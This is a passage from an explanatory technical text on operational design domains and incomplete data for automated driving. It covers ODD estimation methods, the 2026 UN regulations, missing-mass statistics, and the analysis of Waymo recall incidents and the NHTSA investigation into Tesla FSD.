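and counts a condition as part of the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. A condition with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two recorded neighbours, and none to the rest, scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The program sets the widths of the bells from the typical gap between neighbouring points. It makes the bells of isolated points narrower, so that a lone recording adds little of the surrounding space to the ODD. If the developers also supply conditions known to be outside the ODD, the program shrinks the bells that reach those conditions until the conditions score below a fixed limit. It then uses held-back recordings to choose ζ so that no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, of future conditions from the same source falls outside the ODD.

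Christensen and colleagues first tried this on artificial domains with known boundaries. They measured overlap on a scale where 1 means an exact match between the calculated and true regions. The method scored 0.855 for a domain of two separate blobs and 0.775 for one shaped like a banana. A simpler method draws the smallest region without dents or holes around all the points. It scored 0.488 and 0.338 because that region also includes the empty space between the points.

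The second test used early versions of ACAS X, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The team calculated one ODD from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and another from 385,925 for the horizontal part. It then compared each with the known ODD at a million new points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10%, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the known vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings included no states from large parts of either.

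The 10% limit is consistent with these much larger losses because it holds for new conditions from the same source as the recordings. Half of the test points came from across the entire range of the parameters, and most of the rest lay around recorded points. The method is meant to describe where the system can operate, but an engineer who applied the limit to the whole domain would be confusing P_dev with P_op.

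The method is also sensitive to its settings when data are sparse. In a five-dimensional test at a fixed threshold, the overlap was at most 0.029 with the default width rule and up to 0.591 with another. Christensen and colleagues point out that the calculated region shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. The ODD therefore includes dangerous states that were recorded and excludes safe ones that were not. They have not tested the method under distribution shift, and they offer its result as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement.

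An ODD is also harder to calculate for perception, because nobody can give the program a ready list of the dimensions of a street scene. A collision-avoidance system receives a few numbers about the position and motion of two aircraft, and those numbers supply the dimensions. For a street scene, the calculated ODD can't include a relevant condition that the developers did not record as a parameter.

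### The UN rules of 2026

Regulators are now making the ODD part of vehicle law. In June 2026, a UN body adopted two texts that set common rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is meant to also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

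Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, lists what manufacturers must describe in the ODD: its geographic limits, the type, condition and speed limits of its roads, the weather and lighting, and the traffic and other road users. These items are similar to the three groups in ISO 34503. The draft requires manufacturers to argue in a safety case that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its intended scope, rather than to meet numerical performance requirements. Authorities can ask for audits or more tests.

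An ODD belongs to a single driving feature, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary from a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A car with one feature for motorways and another for parking therefore has two ODDs. The safety case must also address how the conditions in an ODD depend on each other. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal to clarify that these dependencies exist between particular values as well as between attributes. For example, the shuttle's table allows a speed of 20 km/h in dry daylight but not in rain.

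There is less agreement on what a vehicle should do after leaving its ODD. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, SAE proposed that the guidance state that the vehicle must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the feature relies on a human to take over. In September 2026, the United Kingdom was still listing open questions about when a feature should switch off after an exit and what the vehicle should record (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

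Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation has to pass through each country's own process, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the global regulation into its own regulations.

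### What the written limits leave open

Sidley's list gives kinds of conditions but not how often they occur. An ODD may permit the shuttle to drive in rain without specifying how often it will. The detector in the day and night example missed twice as many pedestrians in the city as in the test, yet both sets of conditions could comply with the same ODD. From the ODD alone, an engineer could conclude only that the miss rate lies between the daytime 1% and the night-time 6%. In the previous section's terms, an ODD limits which descriptions w can occur but does not specify P(w) within those limits. To narrow the range, the team has to measure how often each condition occurs in the target domain. Checking that the data match those proportions is a separate task from checking that every combination of conditions appears.

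An objective boundary lets two inspectors agree on whether the shuttle is inside its ODD, but the pixels, P(x | w), can still vary greatly within that boundary. Suppose the shuttle is allowed to drive at night where street lighting reaches 10 lux. A light meter on the road could show 10 lux whether the lamp is behind the shuttle, lighting up a pedestrian's face and coat, or behind the pedestrian, leaving only a dark outline. The scene also looks orange under old sodium lamps and white under newer LED lamps.

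A developer can add the direction and colour of the light to the list, much as EASA's two-level scheme adds detail for the network. This helps with differences someone has noticed, but it also gives the team more combinations to record.

Committees and developers choose what goes on the list, and they revise their choices. In the 2022 draft of ISO 34503, the examples of vulnerable road users were motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians and people with disabilities or reduced mobility. The final 2023 standard added horse riders, although they had been on the roads all along. It also widened the definition of environmental conditions to include "other conditions of the environment" that don't count as scenery. This catch-all gives an overlooked condition a place in the taxonomy, but test engineers can't plan recordings of a condition that hasn't been specified.

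### How much a small domain helps

One could argue that these problems come from making the ODD too large, because a company that wants to drive across a continent can't list everything its vehicles will meet, while a shuttle team needs to know only 3.2 km of road.

Limiting the shuttle to a fixed loop lets the team record every junction, lamp and shopfront with the shuttle's own cameras, which removes many of the differences between P_dev(x | w) and P_op(x | w). The team can also estimate P(w) from local counts of rainy hours and cyclists instead of figures for another city. Satellite positioning and a map can check the geographic limit without using the camera. The exclusion of trams is weaker, because the shuttle can apply it only if its perception system recognises a tram. Many object exclusions depend in this way on the detector whose weaknesses they are meant to cover.

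But a fence limits only which buildings the shuttle will meet, not which weather or people. Suppose the shuttle records the loop 20 times a day from February to July. After about 180 days, the team has about 3,600 recordings of every junction but none from autumn. More laps in July would add little about wet leaves or low October sun. The old recordings also match the loop a little less well each time a shop puts up a new awning or the city moves a crossing.

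SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, is a useful test of the reply because its ODD was about as small as an ODD can be. Yet one new figure, the construction worker, accounted for most of the extra misses when the team switched on the check for unfamiliar images. A simulator with a handful of human figures may exaggerate the effect, since training on thousands of real people would expose a detector to more kinds of clothing. Still, the ODD restricted road, light and traffic, but not what the pedestrian wore.

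Tight limits also make the vehicle leave its ODD more often. If the shuttle runs for 4,000 hours a year and rain exceeds 4 mm per hour for 1% of that time, it spends 40 hours a year beyond its limit. If a typical heavy shower lasts half an hour, the shuttle stops about 80 times a year, sometimes with passengers on board and traffic behind. Raising the limit to 8 mm per hour would avoid many of these stops but expose the detector to heavier rain. Operators can also narrow a domain after release, such as by withdrawing from freeways, but by then the vehicles have already met the conditions that prompted the change.

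A small ODD therefore helps most where the danger comes from the scenery, such as an unusual junction or a confusing sign. Developers of a shuttle that travels at 25 km/h or less probably fear a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist most, and a geographic fence does little to limit how those people look or behave.

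## Why recorded data stay incomplete

A small ODD makes data collection easier, but Abrecht and colleagues conclude that "there will always be a gap" between the data a team collects and the ODD. The argument rests on five premises:

1. A driving situation combines many factors, so the number of possible situations is enormous.
2. A few situations are common, and a very large number are rare.
3. Any set of recordings is finite.
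4. Much of the danger lies in the rare situations.
5. The world keeps changing after the recording ends, partly because of the system itself.

If all five premises hold, the data will never cover everything the system meets in operation. The premises alone don't establish how much is missing, or whether it is enough to make the system unsafe.

### Many combinations, most of them rare

Suppose engineers describe a street scene by twelve factors, such as rain, light and road type, each with five possible values. That gives 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. Recording each one for a single second would take almost eight years of non-stop driving, and a thirteenth factor would raise that to 39 years.

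Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore distinguishes the number of all combinations from the smaller "effective" number of states that remain after engineers allow for physics and merge states that behave alike. Other traffic increases the number again. Most simulation tests place one automated vehicle among scripted road users, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) points out that several automated vehicles reacting to each other make the combinatorial explosion worse.

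Difficult scenes are rare in the driving logs of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of these logs for scenes such as complicated construction zones or furniture on the road. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, which left 0.03% of the original mileage.

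Such figures depend on what counts as rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces 1,000 nine-second clips of unusual driving and uses a much looser threshold, which counts even ordinary night driving as rare. Merging existing data sets doesn't solve the problem either. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) combined 14 of them and still found too few rare scenes. Police officers, ships and geese hardly appeared.

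*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law fitted both human and automated driving much better than a bell curve. Under a power law, behaviour becomes rarer only slowly as it becomes more extreme. The result concerns how vehicles move, so it makes a long tail of rare street scenes more plausible but does not show how long that tail is.

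### How much a finite record leaves out

The missing mass is the total probability in operation of all situation types that the data do not contain. Suppose type i has probability pᵢ in each encounter. The chance that n independent encounters include no example of it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the expected missing mass, which in its simplest form is

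E[M₀] = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Each type contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that the record lacks it.

Suppose there are one million types of situation, each with a frequency proportional to 1/rank, so that the tenth most common type is a tenth as frequent as the most common. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the i-th most common type has probability pᵢ = 1/(14.39 · i), where 14.39 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000. The thousand most common types then account for 52% of all encounters, and the other 999,000 account for the remaining 48%.

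After one million encounters, the chance that the record lacks a given type is about 0.1% for the type ranked 10,000th, 50% for the type ranked 100,000th, and 93% for the last type. The expected missing mass across all types is 15%. About 783,000 of the million types are still absent, but most of them are extremely rare.

The same calculation for other record sizes, and for a list of 244 million types with the same 1/rank rule, gives these expected missing masses:

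| Independent encounters | One million types | 244 million types |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31% | 51% |
| 1 million | 15% | 40% |
| 10 million | 2.6% | 28% |
| 100 million | under 0.001% | 17% |

A new encounter reduces the missing mass only if it shows a type the record lacks, and then only by that type's probability. Common types enter the record early, so later discoveries are less frequent and each reduces the missing mass by less. With 244 million types, every tenfold increase in the record lowers the missing mass by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Going from one million to ten million encounters requires nine million more recordings, and the next tenfold increase requires 90 million.

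One example of a type is rarely enough to train or test a detector, so Pal and colleagues also count types with too few examples. If a type needs at least five examples, then in the one-million-type case, 29% of encounters lack adequate data after one million encounters and 13% after ten million.

The result depends heavily on the real distribution of street scenes, which nobody has measured. If all million types were equally common, the missing mass would be 37% after one million encounters but under 0.005% after ten million. If each type's frequency were inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the missing mass would be only 0.07% after one million.

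The missing mass never reaches zero, because every term in the sum is positive, but it can become negligible. After 100 throws of a die, for example, the expected probability of the faces that have not come up is about one in 80 million. The table's middle column shows that a large enough record can cover nearly all of a fixed list of a million types. Data therefore stay incomplete in a way that matters for safety only if the list is far longer than the record or keeps growing.

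### When one cause produces thousands of encounters

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but one event can cause many of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that some answers came late. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

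Those signals all had the same cause, so counting them as 7,000 independent encounters would greatly overstate what the record contains. If every cause produced 100 nearly identical encounters, one million encounters would amount to only 10,000 independent ones, and the expected missing mass in the one-million-type example would be 47% instead of 15%.

Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. A dark traffic signal looks the same to the camera whatever the size of the power cut, but a car may wait much longer for confirmation when many others request it at the same time. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he adds that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. Recordings of isolated dark signals would not have contained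 this situation, however many the company had collected.

### Combinations that make no difference

Many of the 244 million combinations probably make no difference to the detector. If it finds pedestrians equally well on asphalt and concrete, engineers can treat the two as one value. The missing mass depends on such choices, and can range from practically all future images, if every distinct image counts as its own type, to none, if "driving" is the only type. For example, Pal and colleagues took recordings of 14 activities from body-worn motion sensors and divided the activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. This produced 78 observed states, and a larger share of the same recordings then fell into states with few examples.

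Experience with conventional software supports the objection. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, summarises studies in which one or two conditions triggered most failures, and nearly all failures involved no more than six. Testers can then aim to cover small combinations instead of complete combinations of all the factors. Twelve factors with five values each produce only 1,650 pairs of values and 309,375 sets of four, and a single recording contains 66 of the pairs and 495 of the sets of four.

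Neural networks may behave similarly. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) applied one or two changes at a time, such as blur and brightness, to the inputs of networks for five image and language tasks. A second model, trained on the results, predicted how often each network would be correct under three or four changes at once. The aggregate error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network than testing everything.

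This is good enough to find weak spots, but an error anywhere near 7% would be far larger than a miss rate like SMIRK's 0.28%. Arif and colleagues also warn that a lane detector might cope with fog and with motion blur separately, yet fail when both occur. The objection removes much of the combinatorial problem, but only for the factors engineers have listed.

### Generating the rare scenes

Generated data can include many examples of scenes that are rare on the road. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, a neural network that produces what a car's sensors would record as a scene unfolds. Engineers can describe a scene in words and receive camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

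Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. Such scenes can also help in training. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), for example, used simulated hard cases to improve real-world driving.

Simulation is a strong answer to the problem of rarity, but engineers can request only situations they have already thought of, such as meeting an elephant. Random generation could produce scenes that nobody requested, although the generative model learned from a finite set of videos. Simulation can also add missing types of scene, but it does not show how often they occur on the road.

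Generated scenes can also be wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that realistic images may hide errors in physics or in cause and effect. It adds that a simulator's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test and how well its scenes cover the domain. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether simulated tests are sufficient, therefore checks whether each generated scene is valid evidence.

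In April 2026, two months after Waymo presented its flooded cul-de-sac, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. Water across a faster road is a different test from still water in a cul-de-sac, and handling it required more than detecting the water.

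### Recording billions of miles

Large fleets can record far more than any research team. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." By May, Tesla's customers had driven 10.03 billion miles with the company's supervised driving system on and were adding about 29 million a day. CarScoops reported at the time that an unsupervised version still did not appear close.

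That doesn't prove that missing data were the obstacle, since the sensors or the software could also have limited Tesla's progress. But even 10 billion miles of driving can leave many rare types of event unrecorded. Over that distance, a type that happens once per million miles should appear about 10,000 times, which is plenty for training. A type that happens once per 10 billion miles has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If there are 10,000 such types, one of them occurs every million miles on average, and the record will lack about 3,700 of them.

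At 29 million miles a day, doubling the recorded mileage takes almost a year. In the example with 244 million types, doubling the number of independent encounters lowers the missing mass by about 3.5 percentage points. Miles on the same daily commute add less because they are not independent. Developers also have to find the useful moments in the data, as Xu and colleagues did with filters and reviewers. Very high mileage therefore covers moderately rare situations well, but the rarest ones much less well. Proving a low crash rate from mileage is a separate statistical problem.

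### Coping with what is not in the data

Developers find and fix common failures first, so the remaining danger tends to lie in rare situations. Suppose 99.9% of encounters are familiar and one in 10 million of these leads to a crash, while one in 1,000 of the remaining 0.1% does. The rare encounters then cause about ten times as many crashes as the familiar ones. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent event with mild ones.

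A detector may nevertheless handle a situation that its data lack. Pal and colleagues divide a model's accuracy into a part for well-recorded states and a part for the rest. The same can be done for a miss rate. With m for the missing mass,

R = (1 − m) · R_seen + m · R_unseen.

Suppose 15% of the pedestrians a detector encounters are in situations it has not seen before, and it misses 1% of pedestrians in the situations it has seen. If it also misses 1% in the unseen situations, its overall miss rate is 1%. If it misses 20% there, the overall rate is 3.85%.

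Detectors can generalise well. SMIRK's detector, on its own, performed well on the test that included new human figures. Larger models probably have a further advantage, because a model trained on images and text from the internet may recognise an elephant even if no car has recorded one.

Models may lose that knowledge during adaptation or fail to use it when driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* deals with how general models forget some of what they knew when developers train them further on driving data. The study of unusual nine-second clips found that models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path do not yet reliably follow that reasoning.

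Developers can measure R_seen directly, but R_unseen is harder to measure. Testing the model on known situations withheld from training gives useful evidence only if those situations resemble the ones nobody has thought of. Better generalisation can make a large missing mass harmless, but developers still need a reason to believe that it has done so.

### A changing world and a narrower domain

Abrecht and colleagues point out that even a complete record would become outdated as fashion and technology change. A growing fleet also changes the traffic it drives in. If a company puts ten times as many robotaxis on the same streets, each will meet roughly ten times as many other robotaxis, and recordings from the smaller fleet contain few such meetings.

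Operators can respond by narrowing the ODD. After the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It applied the limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the same day. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that California barred the company's cars from freeways in November 2026. Waymo also paused freeway driving throughout the United States that month, according to Anderson (2026) in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*.

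Such limits can remove a known danger within hours, which no data collection could do, but they don't necessarily reduce the missing mass. Suppose 40% of encounters happen on freeways and 60% on city streets, and the data lack 5% of the freeway encounters and 13% of the street encounters. The overall missing mass is about 10%. If the company gives up freeways, the missing mass rises to 13%, because the data covered freeways better than city streets. The risk may still fall, since crashes on city streets usually happen at lower speeds.

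### Incomplete data and acceptable safety

A system can be safe enough even though its data will never cover every situation. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026. By its analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The cars did this with incomplete data, and human drivers also meet situations that are new to them.

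The record covers only driving on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), which reported on an earlier version of the figures. The most catastrophic crashes are also too rare for a comparison of this size to measure reliably. Still, the record is strong evidence that missing data alone do not make a system more dangerous than a human driver.

Even complete data would not prove a detector safe, because it can still fail on cases that the data include, like the wheelchair users in the earlier example. Safety depends on whether the residual risk is acceptable.

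Waymo could calculate its crash rates because its cars had already driven those miles. A developer preparing a first release has no such record and must find other grounds for bounding both the missing mass and the harm the system would do in those unseen situations.

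## Closed freeway lanes, floods and poor visibility: shift on public roads

Waymo's low crash rate is an average over all its driving. In 2026 the company reported several specific conditions in which its cars repeatedly did the wrong thing. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in the United States must file a recall report with NHTSA, the road safety agency, describing the defect, the events behind it and the remedy. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a recall usually means that it changes its own fleet's software or operating limits. The reports are short and do not describe the training data, but they are the most direct public record of what went wrong.

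### From Phoenix ramps to a freeway ban

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned freeway work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures and a better response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a freeway lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. These thirteen entries are a minimum, because Waymo also considered "other events" that it did not list.

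In its first report to NHTSA, on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as planned improvements. It gave more detail in an amended report on 2 July. It had started installing new software on 16 June, begun returning to freeways on 25 June and updated every driverless car by 29 June. According to Waymo, the new software recognises work zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

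Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a new recall report cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates those three incidents to 9 November and reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the entire driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents.

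California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the Highway 101 incident happened on 5 November, the day before the software update. The three entries in the recall report came after the update, so either the incidents are separate or one of the dates is wrong.

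Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the hand-signal update on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. Until that remedy is ready, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, California's ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

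The flood recall also began with an interim measure, which limited when and where the cars could use faster roads. On 6 May Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. In its reply, NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

### Where the cars went wrong

An engineer who wanted to know whether these events were cases of distribution shift would ask whether the condition was inside the ODD, whether the development data contained it, and whether perception or planning failed. The remedy is a further clue, because a company usually changes the part it holds responsible. The recall reports and news accounts suggest the following answers, apart from the question about data:

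| Event | Operating limits at the time | Apparent failure | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April | Allowed the road and the weather | Decision after detecting water | Operating limits |
| Ramp closures, April | Allowed freeways | Recognition of signs | Information about closures |
| Coned-off lanes, May | Allowed freeways | Recognition, priorities or both | Software and operations |
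| Closed lanes, October and November | Allowed freeways | Recognition and avoidance | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
| Police hand signals | Allowed the intersection | Response when an officer was hidden | Software |

The "approved scope of operation" in Waymo's reports is roughly its ODD. The flood remedy excluded additional conditions from that scope, so the scope must have allowed them before. Waymo had approved higher-speed roads in weather that could flood them and relied on the car to deal with any water it met, which is not the same as approving driving through deep water.

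Closed lanes pose a similar problem. Roadworks are common on freeways, so a car allowed on freeways will meet them. The inside of a closed lane was presumably outside the approved scope, and a car that failed to recognise the closure could leave its ODD without detecting anything that would trigger a fallback manoeuvre. Explicitly excluding roadworks from the ODD, as in the shuttle example, would not have helped unless the car could recognise them or had information about them from elsewhere.

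Such information often exists. Unlike most rare events on the road, the Phoenix closures were planned. If Waymo's maps had included them, the cars could have avoided the ramps even if they misread the signs. Waymo's operational changes made use of this advance notice, but a list of planned closures doesn't help when a crew starts early or the police close a lane after a crash.

No public source establishes what the training data contained. WOD-E2E found complicated construction zones in Waymo's logs, but the training data may still have lacked a particular arrangement of cones and lights. Alternatively, the data may have contained plenty of examples that the network learned badly, or the network may have recognised the cones and the planner chose poorly. More recordings would probably help if the arrangement was missing, but they might do nothing if the problem was in the planner.

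The May entries show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Waymo attributed them to the software wrongly putting other freeway hazards first "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause is a planning failure and the second a perception failure, but because of the "and/or", readers can't tell how many of the seven cars had each problem. Wilkins quotes a similar official description of the autumn incidents, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

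The flood looks like a clearer case of bad planning, because the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and continued. Perception may also have contributed, since a camera may be unable to tell how deep the water is, as in the earlier example of a flooded street. If the planner received only a warning of possible deep water, any rule for responding to it would either stop the car for many harmless puddles or occasionally drive it into a flood. A better depth estimate would have eased this tradeoff.

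In the hand-signal case, a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. A detector could have correctly reported no officer in the latest image. The car needed to retain the officer's recent instruction to wait, and no test on single images would measure whether it did.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall with a similar pattern. Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop sign. The cars had responded to the bus at first, so the main difficulty was probably not detecting it in a single image.

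### What a recurrence after a fix can show

Waymo had updated the fleet in June, and the entries resumed in the autumn. A simple count makes the June remedy look nearly useless, with 13 listed entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the expected number of entries is roughly

N · p,

where N is the number of times a Waymo car meets a freeway closure and p is the probability that it drives in. If N was the same in both periods, p fell by only 15%. If the cars met four times as many closures in the autumn, p fell by 79%.

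Waymo has not published N. It restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period, and its fleet grew during the year, so N was probably higher in the autumn. The recall totals can't substitute for N because the 3,871 cars in June included only those able to use freeways without a driver, while the 4,488 in November apparently included all driverless cars.

Waymo also seems to have had different aims for the two updates. In June it mainly tried to lower p, through better recognition and different priorities. It described the update of 6 November as reducing exposure, which means lowering N. Reducing exposure can work as intended and still leave a car just as likely to enter the next closure it meets.

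The three entries within three days of the November update do not by themselves show that the update made matters worse, because they may not be independent. At the earlier pace of eight in 37 days, one would expect about 0.65 entries in three days, and the chance of three or more would be about 3% if the entries were independent. But entries by several cars that reach the same cones on the same night are not independent. If all three cars entered the same closure, their entries are closer to one failure repeated three times. The same applies to the seven entries on 18 May.

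A recurrence may also have a new cause. In April the cars missed signs at ramps, and in May they drove between cones. Software that fixes both problems could still fail when, for example, a police car blocks part of the gap or a crew has moved the cones. News reports would describe all of these as cars entering closed lanes. A new cause would suggest that the team had not recorded or imagined the situation, while the return of an old cause would suggest that the repair was inadequate.

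The November entries prove that p was still above zero. In its tests before returning to freeways, Waymo therefore either missed some way of entering a closure, or found it and left a risk it considered acceptable. Either way, regulators have reason to ask for stronger evidence before Waymo returns to freeways again.

The school-bus investigation raises the same problem of exposure. NHTSA has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the software update. If NHTSA's count covered three months of school before the update and nine after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the update even if it had halved the monthly rate. Waymo says it has received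 no citations since March, but police don't issue a citation for every violation. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

### Weighing the gaps against the crash record

None of the eleven autumn entries caused a collision, while Waymo's overall figures suggest that its cars prevent many. The company expresses the difference as a percentage. In outline, the calculation is

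reduction = 1 − (C_W / M_W) / (C_H / M_H),

where C is the number of crashes and M the number of miles, for Waymo (W) and for a human benchmark (H). In June, The American Bazaar (2026) reported Waymo's claim of a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse over more than 170 million miles. That is a 92% reduction, close to the 95% that Waymo later reported for more than 270 million miles.

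The result depends on the human benchmark. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles on busy streets and one on quiet streets, and do half of their driving on each. Their average is 1.5. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving on busy streets, the fair benchmark is the human rate for that same mix, which is 1.8. A robotaxi rate of 0.36 is 80% below the fair benchmark but only 76% below the human average. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable. Engineers use the same kind of weighting by conditions to correct a test score under covariate shift. It can correct only for differences in conditions that are recorded in both sets of crash data.

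Serious crashes are also few, so the percentage reduction is uncertain even after hundreds of millions of miles. In a hypothetical case where the benchmark predicted 60 serious crashes and Waymo had three, the measured reduction would be 95%, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement on human driving.

The comparison measures harm, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone does not affect it. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. Because several cars entered the same closure, the entries were not fully independent, and the true limit is higher.

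The cars could therefore have an excellent average safety record and still be dangerous in particular situations. If the cars in the invented example also entered work zones 24 times, with a 5% chance of a serious crash each time, the expected number of serious crashes would rise from 3 to 4.2, and the reduction would fall from 95% to 93%. The cars would still be far safer than human drivers overall, but work zones would account for more than a quarter of their expected serious crashes.

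A low crash rate on mapped urban roads is also poor evidence about freeway work zones. California's regulator had to consider who bears the risk, and Rivers reports that it referred to the construction workers in the zones the cars had entered. These workers gain little from a lower crash rate elsewhere in the city.

On the other hand, if robotaxis are kept off freeways, some passengers will ride with human drivers instead, and others will take longer robotaxi routes on city streets. Whether the ban reduces total harm depends on freeway crash rates, which the overall percentage doesn't show separately. The case for the ban is stronger if Waymo can fix the problem quickly, because the benefits of freeway driving are then lost only briefly.

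### When the cameras can't see well

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, so a human must watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor to detect when poor visibility degrades the system and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether this monitor works.

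NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, covering four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

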